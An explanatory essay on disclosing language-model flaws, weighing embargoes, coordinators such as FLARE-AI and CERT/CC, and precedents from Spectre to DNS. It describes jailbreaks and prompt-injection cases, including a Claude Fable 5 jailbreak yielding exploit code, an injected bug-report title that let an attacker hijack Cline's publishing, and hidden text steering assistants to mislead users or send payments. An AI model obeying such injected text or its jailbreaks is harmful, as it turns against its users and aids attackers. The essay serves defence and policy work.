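Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (April 2024) describes a jailbreak that uses very long inputs and worked on the company's own models and those of competitors. Anthropic briefed other developers and academics in confidence before publishing, though it did not state how long before, and had some mitigations in place by the time of publication. Training the model to refuse such inputs only meant that the attacker needed longer ones. Screening and altering the input before it reached the model worked better, and in one case reduced the attack success rate from 61 to 2 per cent. A strict limit on input length would have stopped the attack entirely, but would also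 have removed a feature that users wanted.

Anthropic released the technical details anyway. It hoped other researchers would help find mitigations, and thought someone else would soon discover the attack if they had not already. It also judged that the models of the time did not pose truly catastrophic risks, though future models might. This last reason for publishing in full becomes weaker as models become more capable.

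*No, of Course I Can!* (2025), a study of attacks through fine-tuning, gives clearer dates. Fine-tuning services let customers train a hosted model further on their own data. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal security report six days later. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and paid a bounty on 21 February, 35 days after the first message. The researchers also told Anthropic. Both companies confirmed that they understood the flaw and gave permission to publish, but neither company's statement mentions a repair. The researchers published partly to forewarn other model providers, which suggests that those providers had received no private notice.

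In this case secrecy ended once two companies understood the problem, even though they had not solved it. This is a workable point to end an embargo on a flaw that has no fix. But asking a company for permission to publish lets it delay publication by withholding permission.

A case from June 2026 also involved a government. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report and imposed export controls on 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier to block the technique.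 The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* (2026) quotes the company's description of it as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. The company had a commercial interest in judging the jailbreak minor. The public knew within days that someone had found it, but Anthropic's account leaves out the prompts. Whatever the jailbreak's severity, this case shows that disclosure can tell customers which product is at risk without telling attackers how to exploit it.

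Private notice can also go unanswered. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes one such case. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He used the e-mail address that the company names for such problems, but received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies may avoid answering for fear of liability, because a record of the report could later help someone sue for negligence.

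Project Zero's 90-day deadline puts pressure on vendors because the team is willing to publish when it expires. Someone who finds a language-model flaw and thinks publishing it could help people build a weapon can't credibly make the same threat, so they have little leverage.

### What the time can buy

Blocking a known instance takes the least time. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to train, test and deploy its classifier for Fable 5, so an embargo of a few weeks can be enough. The benefit may last only until someone finds a variation.

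Redesigning a product takes longer. Microsoft took about four months to repair EchoLeak. But much of this work does not require secrecy. Developers have known about prompt injection since 2022 and can limit their agents' abilities without waiting for another report. An embargo helps with redesign mainly when a report describes an attack route that the developer had overlooked and most attackers do not know, such as the trusted Teams service in EchoLeak.

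An embargo can also give a developer time to warn deployers, the companies that use the model in their own products or operations. A deployer told that a feature is at risk can switch it off, log the agent out of sensitive accounts or require approval for outgoing messages. These precautions don't require a patch or knowledge of the attack. However, each warning increases the number of people who know that an undisclosed flaw exists. Limiting the notice to the feature and the precaution reduces the risk that outsiders will work out the attack but does not remove it, since outsiders in 2017 worked out much of Meltdown from similar hints.

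Who should receive a warning depends on who the victim is. Users can benefit from knowing about a prompt injection, but a detailed warning about a jailbreak would also reach people who want to misuse the model. For jailbreaks, it is more useful to warn the model's developer, other developers whose models may have the same flaw, and authorities that can prepare for the misuse.

### Hosted models, open weights and downstream products

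A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls, so the developer can change it for everyone at once. This nearly eliminates the phase of disclosure in which people install the mitigation. Responders to Spectre had to wait for the owners of many computers to install updates, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its users and later restore it with a new classifier. Cloud partners can still add a delay. Anthropic restored the model on its own services first and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible.

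Changes to a hosted model also reveal less to attackers than the Linux patches did in 2017. Anyone could read those patches, but a developer who retrains a hosted model or adds a classifier does not have to publish any code, so outsiders can only infer the change from how the model responds.

This secrecy makes the mitigation harder to check. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users often cannot see which version of a hosted model they are using, and cannot reproduce a problem once the developer has dealt with it. The person who found the flaw may therefore be unable to prove that it existed when the embargo ends. If the attack worked only some of the time, a few failed attempts will not show whether the developer has mitigated it. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes and an automated process for verifying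 reports.

The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can publish a safer version but can't recall the copies already in circulation. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person holding the copy and has no reason to replace it. In that case, an embargo can protect later releases and hosted models with the same flaw, but not the version already released.

Anyone who runs an assistant on an open model is a potential victim of prompt injection and will probably want an update. But the model's developer may not know who these people are, and many of them may have trained their copies further. Musser and colleagues warn that attacks and mitigations may not transfer well to such altered versions. Like developers of open models, chip makers in 2017 couldn't recall their products, but they could distribute updates through a limited number of operating-system and computer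 companies.

The companies that build on language models are harder to reach. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a flaw in one model can recur in dozens of products built on the same technology. Musser and colleagues found no standard way to track models and their flaws, which made it difficult to know how many systems were vulnerable. Identifying the responsible company can also be difficult, because one organisation may own the original model and another the fine-tuned version. The developer of a hosted model knows its direct customers, but may not know everything they have built or who uses it.

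Many AI companies also lack a public channel for reporting flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors and found no such channel at 96 of them, or 36 per cent. Only 18 per cent explicitly addressed AI security in their disclosure documents. When policies dealt with prompt injection or jailbreaks, they put prompt injection in scope 71 per cent of the time and jailbreaks 27 per cent. Informing every company would also make a leak more likely. At the invented leak rate from the earlier example, 0.5 per cent per organisation per month, 264 informed companies would have only about a 27 per cent chance of keeping the flaw secret for one month.

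Anyone with access to a model may also find the attack independently. Rediscovering Meltdown took specialists, although two groups did so while the embargo was still in force. Finding a jailbreak may take only a chat window and patience. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If a model has that many, keeping one secret does very little to protect it. Secrecy helps more when working jailbreaks are rare.

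### When secrecy helps: an example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on rediscovery. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that publishing a prompt injection technique leads to 1,000 attempts in the following month, each with a 50 per cent chance of success. Informed users take precautions that avert a quarter of the successes. Immediate publication then results in:

```
1,000 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 375 successful attacks
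```

If the finder and the developer keep the technique secret for a month, only people who have discovered it themselves can use it. With 100 covert attempts and no informed users, 50 attacks succeed in that month, far fewer than 375.

The comparison should also include what happens after the embargo. Suppose publication sets off a single wave of 1,000 attempts, whenever it happens, and a successful mitigation cuts the success rate from 50 to 10 per cent before publication.

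| Choice | Successes during the secret month | Successes after publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | None | 375 | 375 |
| Secrecy, 100 covert attempts, mitigation ready | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| Secrecy, 100 covert attempts, no mitigation | 50 | 375 | 425 |
| Secrecy, 800 covert attempts, mitigation ready | 400 | 75 | 475 |

Secrecy works well in the second row because few attackers know the technique and the developer uses the month to produce a mitigation. If no mitigation results, the embargo only postpones the 375 successful attacks and adds 50 covert ones. In the last row, the technique belongs to a class that is already public, so many attackers find their own version. The 400 successful attacks during the secret month alone exceed the 375 from immediate publication. When the later wave is included, an embargo that produces this mitigation reduces the total number of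 successful attacks only if there are fewer than 600 covert attempts.

The calculation assumes a single wave of attacks. If attackers instead made 1,000 attempts every month until the developer retired the model, a month of secrecy with few covert attempts would prevent some attacks even without a mitigation. The calculation also assumes that the developer makes no progress against the flaw during the wave that follows immediate publication. If the developer can change a hosted model within days, immediate publication would do less harm than the table shows.

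The assumption that warning users averts a quarter of the attacks does not hold for a jailbreak, because the users are the attackers. Immediate publication would then result in 500 successes, which strengthens the case for secrecy. The table also counts all successes equally, though the harm from each can vary enormously. One answer that helps someone build a weapon may matter more than hundreds that repeat public sources.

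After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack requires, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the partners have since published a version for cybersecurity. Anthropic proposed the scale for deciding how urgently to respond, but it could also help decide how long an embargo should last. An obscure technique that gives attackers a large advantage is worth keeping secret for longer than one that people already share online.

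### Who could coordinate

Finders often report to a single developer, whose terms can be very different from an embargo's. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but require finders to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's terms, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, forbid finders to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. Unlike an embargo, this restriction has no end date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether finders may warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

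Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is closer to coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing, and tell other affected developers. But the programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of misuse. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google argues that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole family of jailbreaks from a few examples.

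A central coordinator could spare finders from approaching each company separately. Notifying a dozen organisations could take a finder a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026). Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standardised reports to everyone affected. Some of the researchers behind related work then built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when those competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. The forms they compared had 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous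 reports.

FLARE-AI turns this into one submission:

1. The reporter answers three questions, on whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For such material, the tool refers the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report.
2. The reporter fills in six required fields and as many optional ones as they wish, up to about 30 in all.
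3. The software produces a report that other systems can process automatically, and suggests recipients based on the affected model.
4. The reporter downloads the report or chooses who should receive it.

By default, FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating a collection of unpatched flaws for attackers to steal. But after a report is delivered, an embargo still requires somebody to agree on a publication date with the recipients, find out who else is affected and decide what to do if one party wants to publish early.

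CERT/CC has done this work for ordinary software for decades. FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating cases with vendors. CERT/CC's experts and a specialised AI security team at Carnegie Mellon are to review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. CERT/CC could also check whether a flaw found in one model appears in other vendors' products. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the university's Software Engineering Institute, says the person who finds a flaw usually doesn't do this.

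CERT/CC has some experience with machine learning. Cattell and colleagues mention a note it issued in 2019 about a malware detector made by Cylance, although that flaw received no CVE number. Jailbreaks will probably not receive numbers either, because of the exclusions in the CVE rules. CERT/CC could still coordinate a jailbreak case without a number, but it would have to identify the affected products in some other way.

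Much of the new system is still a plan. FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, while its developers were still building the other connections. Carnegie Mellon University describes what its experts will do with incoming reports, but gives no example of a completed case. In tests by Longpre and colleagues, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster mitigation. The team has also postponed work on flaws that spread through fine-tuned models and products built on them, so FLARE-AI does not yet solve the problem of unlisted downstream vendors.

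Sharing among the largest developers is further along. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued early on that developers needed a process for telling each other about flaws, and said the company was piloting one with others. The main channel is now the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that it has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

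Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks under the agreement, and that this has supported their work on safeguards. The update doesn't give the number of reports or how long mitigations took, so outsiders can't tell how well the exchange works. At that point the Forum only intended to test sharing with developers outside its membership. Those include xAI and all Chinese developers, who may learn of a jailbreak that works on their models only from the finder or the public.

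The Forum's account and the finding of Longpre and colleagues that there is little evidence of sharing can both be right, because the Forum's exchange is confidential and a survey of reporting systems would show little of it. An exchange of jailbreak collections differs from an embargo on a particular flaw, because it does not by itself determine when to publish.

Governments may learn of serious flaws earlier than they did in 2017, when the chip makers told no US agency before publication. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse set up under an executive order of 2 June 2026. In an issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes such voluntary briefings, which can be informal and continuous, but calls for clearer rules and protections for companies that share information.

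Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. The clearinghouse would then help finders publish, and would release figures on the number of jailbreaks and how long each developer took to respond. Until such a body exists, they ask the Forum's members to use their own channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

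## Whether Spectre is the right precedent

A precedent helps security engineers if it points them to defences that work. Explicit comparisons between Spectre and language-model flaws seem to be rare in serious sources. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make the comparison in one paragraph of *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a position paper on red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They write that many well-known AI flaws have no known fix, and name Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) as older examples of the same problem. BGP is the insecure but entrenched system that networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic. In such cases, they write, the industry patches known attacks where it can, makes other attacks harder and layers several defences.

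*Why prompt injection won't go away*, a post on the browser maker Ulaa's blog, also draws the parallel, but company marketing is weak support for it. Better-known comparisons are with SQL injection, the old telephone network and employees who fall for scams.

### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the argument from analogy runs:

1. The flaw comes from a feature that people want.
2. Products from different makers share the flaw.
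3. The available defences are partial.
4. Spectre had these three properties, and it led to years of new variants and mitigations that involved many companies.
5. People should therefore expect a long series of variants of the language-model flaws, plan for lasting mitigation, and coordinate disclosure across companies.

Part of this conclusion doesn't depend on Spectre. Developers have to keep mitigating a flaw that has no fix, and companies that share a flaw have reason to talk to each other. Spectre adds evidence about how long this can last, but only from one case.

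The first premise holds for Spectre, whose root cause is the feature itself. Prompt injection is less closely tied to a feature, because users don't want an assistant to obey strangers. If researchers found a way to make models keep the roles apart, much of prompt injection would be fixable, as Meltdown was. The premise is weaker still for universal adversarial suffixes, because no user benefits when a meaningless string overrides a model's refusal. At most, this weakness may be hard to separate from the flexibility people value.

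Chip makers clearly share their flaw. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Branch Target Reuse as a threat to all three companies' processors, and SC Media points out that the RISC-V results challenge the assumption that simpler architectures are immune. Language models also share classes of flaws, but an attack on one model often fails on another. The same is true of processors, since Meltdown did not work on AMD's chips and the only complete interrupt injection attack is on an AMD chip. Companies whose models share a class of flaw have reason to exchange defences and testing methods. A joint embargo on one attack makes sense only if the attack also works, or plausibly could work, on the other companies' models.

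Few specialists would deny that today's defences are partial. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June. It is less clear how long the problem will last. Computer owners keep a processor for years, whereas developers release new models every few months. Attack success rates have fallen sharply from one model to the next. Sinha and colleagues also argue that AI systems are not yet locked into insecure designs, as the internet is with BGP, so the industry could still standardise on safer ones.

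New attacks on language models have kept coming. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days, and traced all four attacks to the same flaw. But "variant" means something different for prompt injection than for Spectre. Finding a new Spectre variant can take specialists months, because they need another predictor or another gap in a defence, whereas a new prompt injection may need only a new sentence. Developers learn little from counting new wordings, so it is more useful to count new routes into the system, such as an agent's stored memory.

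Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable AI flaw as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability, much as the CWE and CVE catalogues do. They add that disclosure may need longer timelines and more participants, but the Spectre embargo shows the risk of combining the two.

### What counts as a violation

Processors and operating systems are supposed to stop one program from reading another's memory. Researchers can test this by counting how many protected bytes an attack recovers correctly, which requires no value judgements.

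The promise was less formal than it seemed, since chip specifications did not cover timing. *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (2025) argues that a viable interface between hardware and software requires formal specifications. In a browser, the hardware does not separate two websites that share a process, so a Spectre attack by one on the other breaks the browser's promise rather than the chip's. Vendors can disagree about whether they have to prevent a leak, as they did over interrupt injection. But none of this makes it hard to tell whether secret data has leaked.

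Each developer sets a policy on what its models should refuse, and can change it. To establish that a jailbreak worked, someone has to apply that policy to the model's answer and judge how dangerous the content is. In the dispute over the claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, for example, both sides could have looked at the same text and still disagreed about whether the jailbreak worked.

Cattell and colleagues distinguish objective flaws in security and privacy from subjective ethical ones, such as social bias. They also treat a one-off mistake as normal if it falls within a model's expected error rate. A single harmful answer might therefore not be a flaw, whereas no chip maker would accept a chip that leaked passwords at some expected rate.

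Prompt injection lies between these cases. Some of its effects are as clear as a leaked byte, such as an outsider receiving a user's private e-mail. Whether others are harmful depends on what the user would have wanted. In an April 2026 post about injections on public web pages, Google described a site with instructions for AI assistants to include relevant context in their summaries. Google considered this benign, but said a similar instruction could add misinformation. Other sites had instructions for assistants to promote the site's business, or for AI agents to stay away. In all these cases an outsider wrote text to steer the model, but the text does not always harm the user.

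AI companies have no agreed test for what counts as a flaw, so they treat reports differently. Piao and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of AI vendors clarify which reports of AI flaws they accept. Another 44 per cent do not mention such reports, and 39 per cent reject them or have no disclosure channel. The person who finds a flaw may therefore have to argue that it is one before anyone discusses an embargo.

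For prompt injection, developers can turn part of the duty into a rule that software can check, such as a ban on sending text from a user's mailbox to an address outside the company. A tester can then see whether an attack broke the rule, much as with memory isolation. Developers can't write an equally precise rule for harmful answers, because the same facts about chemistry may be harmless in one answer and dangerous in another. On this point, Spectre is a much better precedent for prompt injection than for suffixes.

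### Real-world use and the skill required

There is almost no public record of criminals using Spectre. A month after the disclosure, there were reports of malware based on the published attack code. Grooten (2018), in *There is no evidence in-the-wild malware is using Meltdown or Spectre*, traced them to a list of almost 140 files compiled by AV-Test, which tests security software. AV-Test itself believed that most, if not all, of the files were demonstrations.

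In 2021 a researcher named Voisin found working Spectre exploits for Windows and Linux on VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files for malware. According to The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online*, the Linux version could copy the file that stores user account details. The exploits were linked to CANVAS, a tool the company Immunity made for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission. The Record found no evidence that anyone had used them in a real attack.

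Exploiting Spectre takes a lot of skill. Voisin (2021), in *Spectre exploits in the "wild"*, describes how the Linux exploit finds the file system's master record in memory, then the record for the file it wants, then the address of the file's contents, and finally reads those contents. According to *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026), an attacker running Spectre from JavaScript has to build a reliable gadget that reads out of bounds, keep the processor speculating long enough to leave a trace, and remove the right data from the cache so that the trace is measurable.

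A Spectre attack may be slow. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that researchers stole a login token from another customer's program on Cloudflare's cloud service. At the maximum rate of 12 bits per second, stealing a 300-byte token would take more than three minutes. Cloudflare says it has mitigated the attack.

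At least one documented prompt injection attack has had real consequences. On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding agent. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* summarises reports that the attacker used prompt injection against a Claude-based workflow that sorted incoming bug reports. The attacker then planted data in a cache that other automated jobs used, and obtained the credentials for publishing new versions. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a blog's account that the injection was in the title of a bug report, and that people downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times in eight hours.

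That version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without users' consent. Cline called OpenClaw non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had been exposed, but an attacker with the same access could have installed something worse. Anyone could have written the title, but getting from there to the publishing credentials took more expertise.

Most other known attempts are crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the injections, and about 70 per cent were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. In 5,200 experiments on 13 models, smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8 per cent of cases when given the page as plain text. Models complied less often when the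 page's structure was preserved.

Google likewise found mainly pranks, experiments and attempts at self-promotion, with few attempts to steal data, but the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's search began with known phrases and left out most social media, so it probably missed the better-disguised attacks. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but thought that templates shared between websites pointed to organised tools.

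Criminal uses of prompt injection are becoming more specific. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports its first observed case of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. These reports show intent, but not how often the attacks succeed or how much money victims lose.

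The record of Spectre attacks is less complete than the record of prompt injections. Spectre leaves no traces in ordinary logs, so some attacks may have gone unnoticed, whereas a prompt injection is text that researchers can search for. But this probably explains only part of the difference in the number of recorded attacks. An attacker who wants a password has easier methods than Spectre, and hiding a sentence on a web page takes almost no effort.

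How easily a flaw can be exploited affects how much risk an operator can accept. Grooten wrote in a 2018 tweet, reproduced by The Record, that for most people and organisations "the cure was going to be worse than the disease". That was a defensible view of Spectre, and some administrators still switch off mitigations to regain speed. An operator who applied the same reasoning to an agent that reads strangers' messages would underestimate how easily someone could attack it.

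Making an adversarial suffix requires an open model and an automated search, but anyone can copy a finished one into a chat window. A Spectre exploit is harder for others to reuse because it usually has to match the victim's processor and software.

### SQL injection and telephone signalling

SQL injection is possible when a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. Someone who took SQL injection as the model for prompt injection would look for a similar separation and expect it to solve the problem.

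David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. Programmers could prevent SQL injection by enforcing a distinction between instructions and data that databases already make, but language models don't make that distinction. Developers with experience of web security may therefore trust a product that claims to stop prompt injection, or give an agent too much access. CaMeL does enforce a similar separation for the sequence of an agent's actions. But an assistant has to interpret a document to summarise it, whereas a database can store a visitor's text without interpreting it.

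David C still thinks the history of SQL injection is instructive. People first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after many websites depended on databases without protecting them. Safer defaults made the attack rare after a decade of breaches. He fears the same pattern as companies build language models into most applications. The lesson is to design for the flaw before widespread adoption, and it holds even if no fix equivalent to the parameterised query ever appears.

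Telephone networks once mixed commands and data in the same way. In his blog post *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier recalls that in the 1960s, playing a 2,600-hertz tone into an AT&T pay phone gave the caller free calls. John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complicated or try to keep them secret, but none of this could stop the whole class of attacks, because commands travelled on the same line as callers' voices. Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s, moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working.

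The telephone precedent supports long-term research into new designs, with piecemeal defences in the meantime. Schneier doubts that current models allow data to be separated from instructions, because people want the input to change what the model does. Separation was easier in a telephone switch, which could carry a conversation without interpreting it. Schneier still expects researchers to find a way someday.

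### The confused deputy and phishing

A confused deputy is a program that someone else tricks into misusing its special privileges. In the standard example, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler had permission to write to a protected folder that contained a billing file. A user who had no access to that file named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler could have avoided this by using only the user's permissions for files the user named.

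David C recommends viewing a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". An ordinary deputy can check whose authority it is using, but he argues that nobody can make a language model immune to confusion. He therefore says developers should limit what a confused model can do, using ordinary software rather than another model. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

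In the Cline case, any stranger could submit a bug report, so under this rule a workflow that read one would have had only a stranger's privileges and could not have changed the cache that other jobs used. The attacker could still have made the workflow sort the report wrongly. The rule also has a serious drawback, because an assistant that loses its privileges whenever it reads outside mail can't answer that mail on the user's behalf.

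Restricting privileges does little against an assistant that misleads its user. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. The e-mail had a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the recipient ignored the e-mail, the assistant might present it as legitimate or urgent in its summary. The assistant needs only permission to summarise mail to do this. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

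Phishing is a better precedent for this kind of deception. Companies know that some employees will fall for fraudulent messages, so they filter mail, watch for repeated attempts and require a second person to approve payments. Barracuda recommends similar measures for AI assistants, including human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details. It also recommends removing hidden text before a model reads a message.

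However, copies of one model share the same weaknesses, while employees differ from each other. An attacker can also often test an injection in private on the same product first, which a scammer can't do with employees. Human approval is also less reliable if it is based on a summary that the attacker has influenced. The approval screen should therefore show payment details taken directly from the payment software.

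### The DNS flaw of 2008

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates website names into network addresses. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a practical way to make DNS servers accept forged answers, so an attacker could send visitors to a false website. Software makers released patches together on 8 July and planned to keep the details secret until Kaminsky's conference talk in August, but outsiders worked out the attack, and the details were public within two weeks.

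Like the Spectre embargo, this one ended early, but the patches were already available. Developers of hosted models can also deploy a mitigation before explaining the attack, but this works only if the mitigation is still useful once the attack is public.

The DNS patches were of this kind, although they did not remove the root cause. Before them, a forger had to guess a number with 65,536 possible values. The patches also randomised the network port (a number that identifies a connection), which raised the total to as many as four billion combinations. A complete remedy required cryptographic signatures, which domain owners and network operators had to adopt. OpenAI cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate against its automated attacker to about an eighteenth of the earlier level. A mitigation that only lowers the odds can be adequate, but the DNS patches lowered them by a factor in the tens of thousands,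 and did so for all forgeries of this type, not just the ones in a test.

### The best fit for each flaw

The confused deputy fits prompt injection best because it describes an outsider who lacks authority, a user who has it, and a model that uses it on the outsider's behalf. It also leads to a defence that works regardless of how the attacker words the text. David C's qualification is necessary because the classical remedy works only if a program can keep track of whose request it is carrying out. Phishing is the better comparison when the attacker only wants the assistant to give its user false information.

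Spectre remains useful for planning because it shows how long new attacks can keep appearing within one class of flaw. It is little help in designing an agent. A chip has to run strangers' programs at full speed, but a developer can often keep an agent from reading strangers' text while it has access to anything valuable.

The confused deputy does not fit adversarial suffixes, because the user types the suffix and nobody else's authority is involved. Telephone fraud is closer in that the attacker was also the customer. But a separate channel for commands would not help against suffixes, because the harmful request comes from someone who is entitled to make requests. Spectre is similar in that attacks can be discovered automatically and partly transfer between makers, but adversarial suffixes lack Spectre's clear test of a violation.

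The closest precedent for suffixes is the attack they developed from, altered images that still fool image classifiers after years of research. In a 2019 talk, Nicholas Carlini, who later helped break the twelve defences described above, compared research on these attacks to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a formal mathematical basis in the 1940s. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which reports the comparison, also found through interviews at 28 organisations that most engineers and incident responders were not equipped to protect their systems against such attacks.

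Before Shannon, people designed ciphers, trusted them and saw others break them, with no theory to show which were secure. A developer who takes this history seriously will treat every defence against suffixes as provisional, pay independent attackers to test it, and avoid relying on refusal alone where one harmful answer could do great damage. Cryptographers eventually defined security exactly and built systems that met their definitions, some under unproven assumptions. Jailbreak researchers may find this harder, because they would first have to define a harmful answer as exactly as Shannon defined a secret message.
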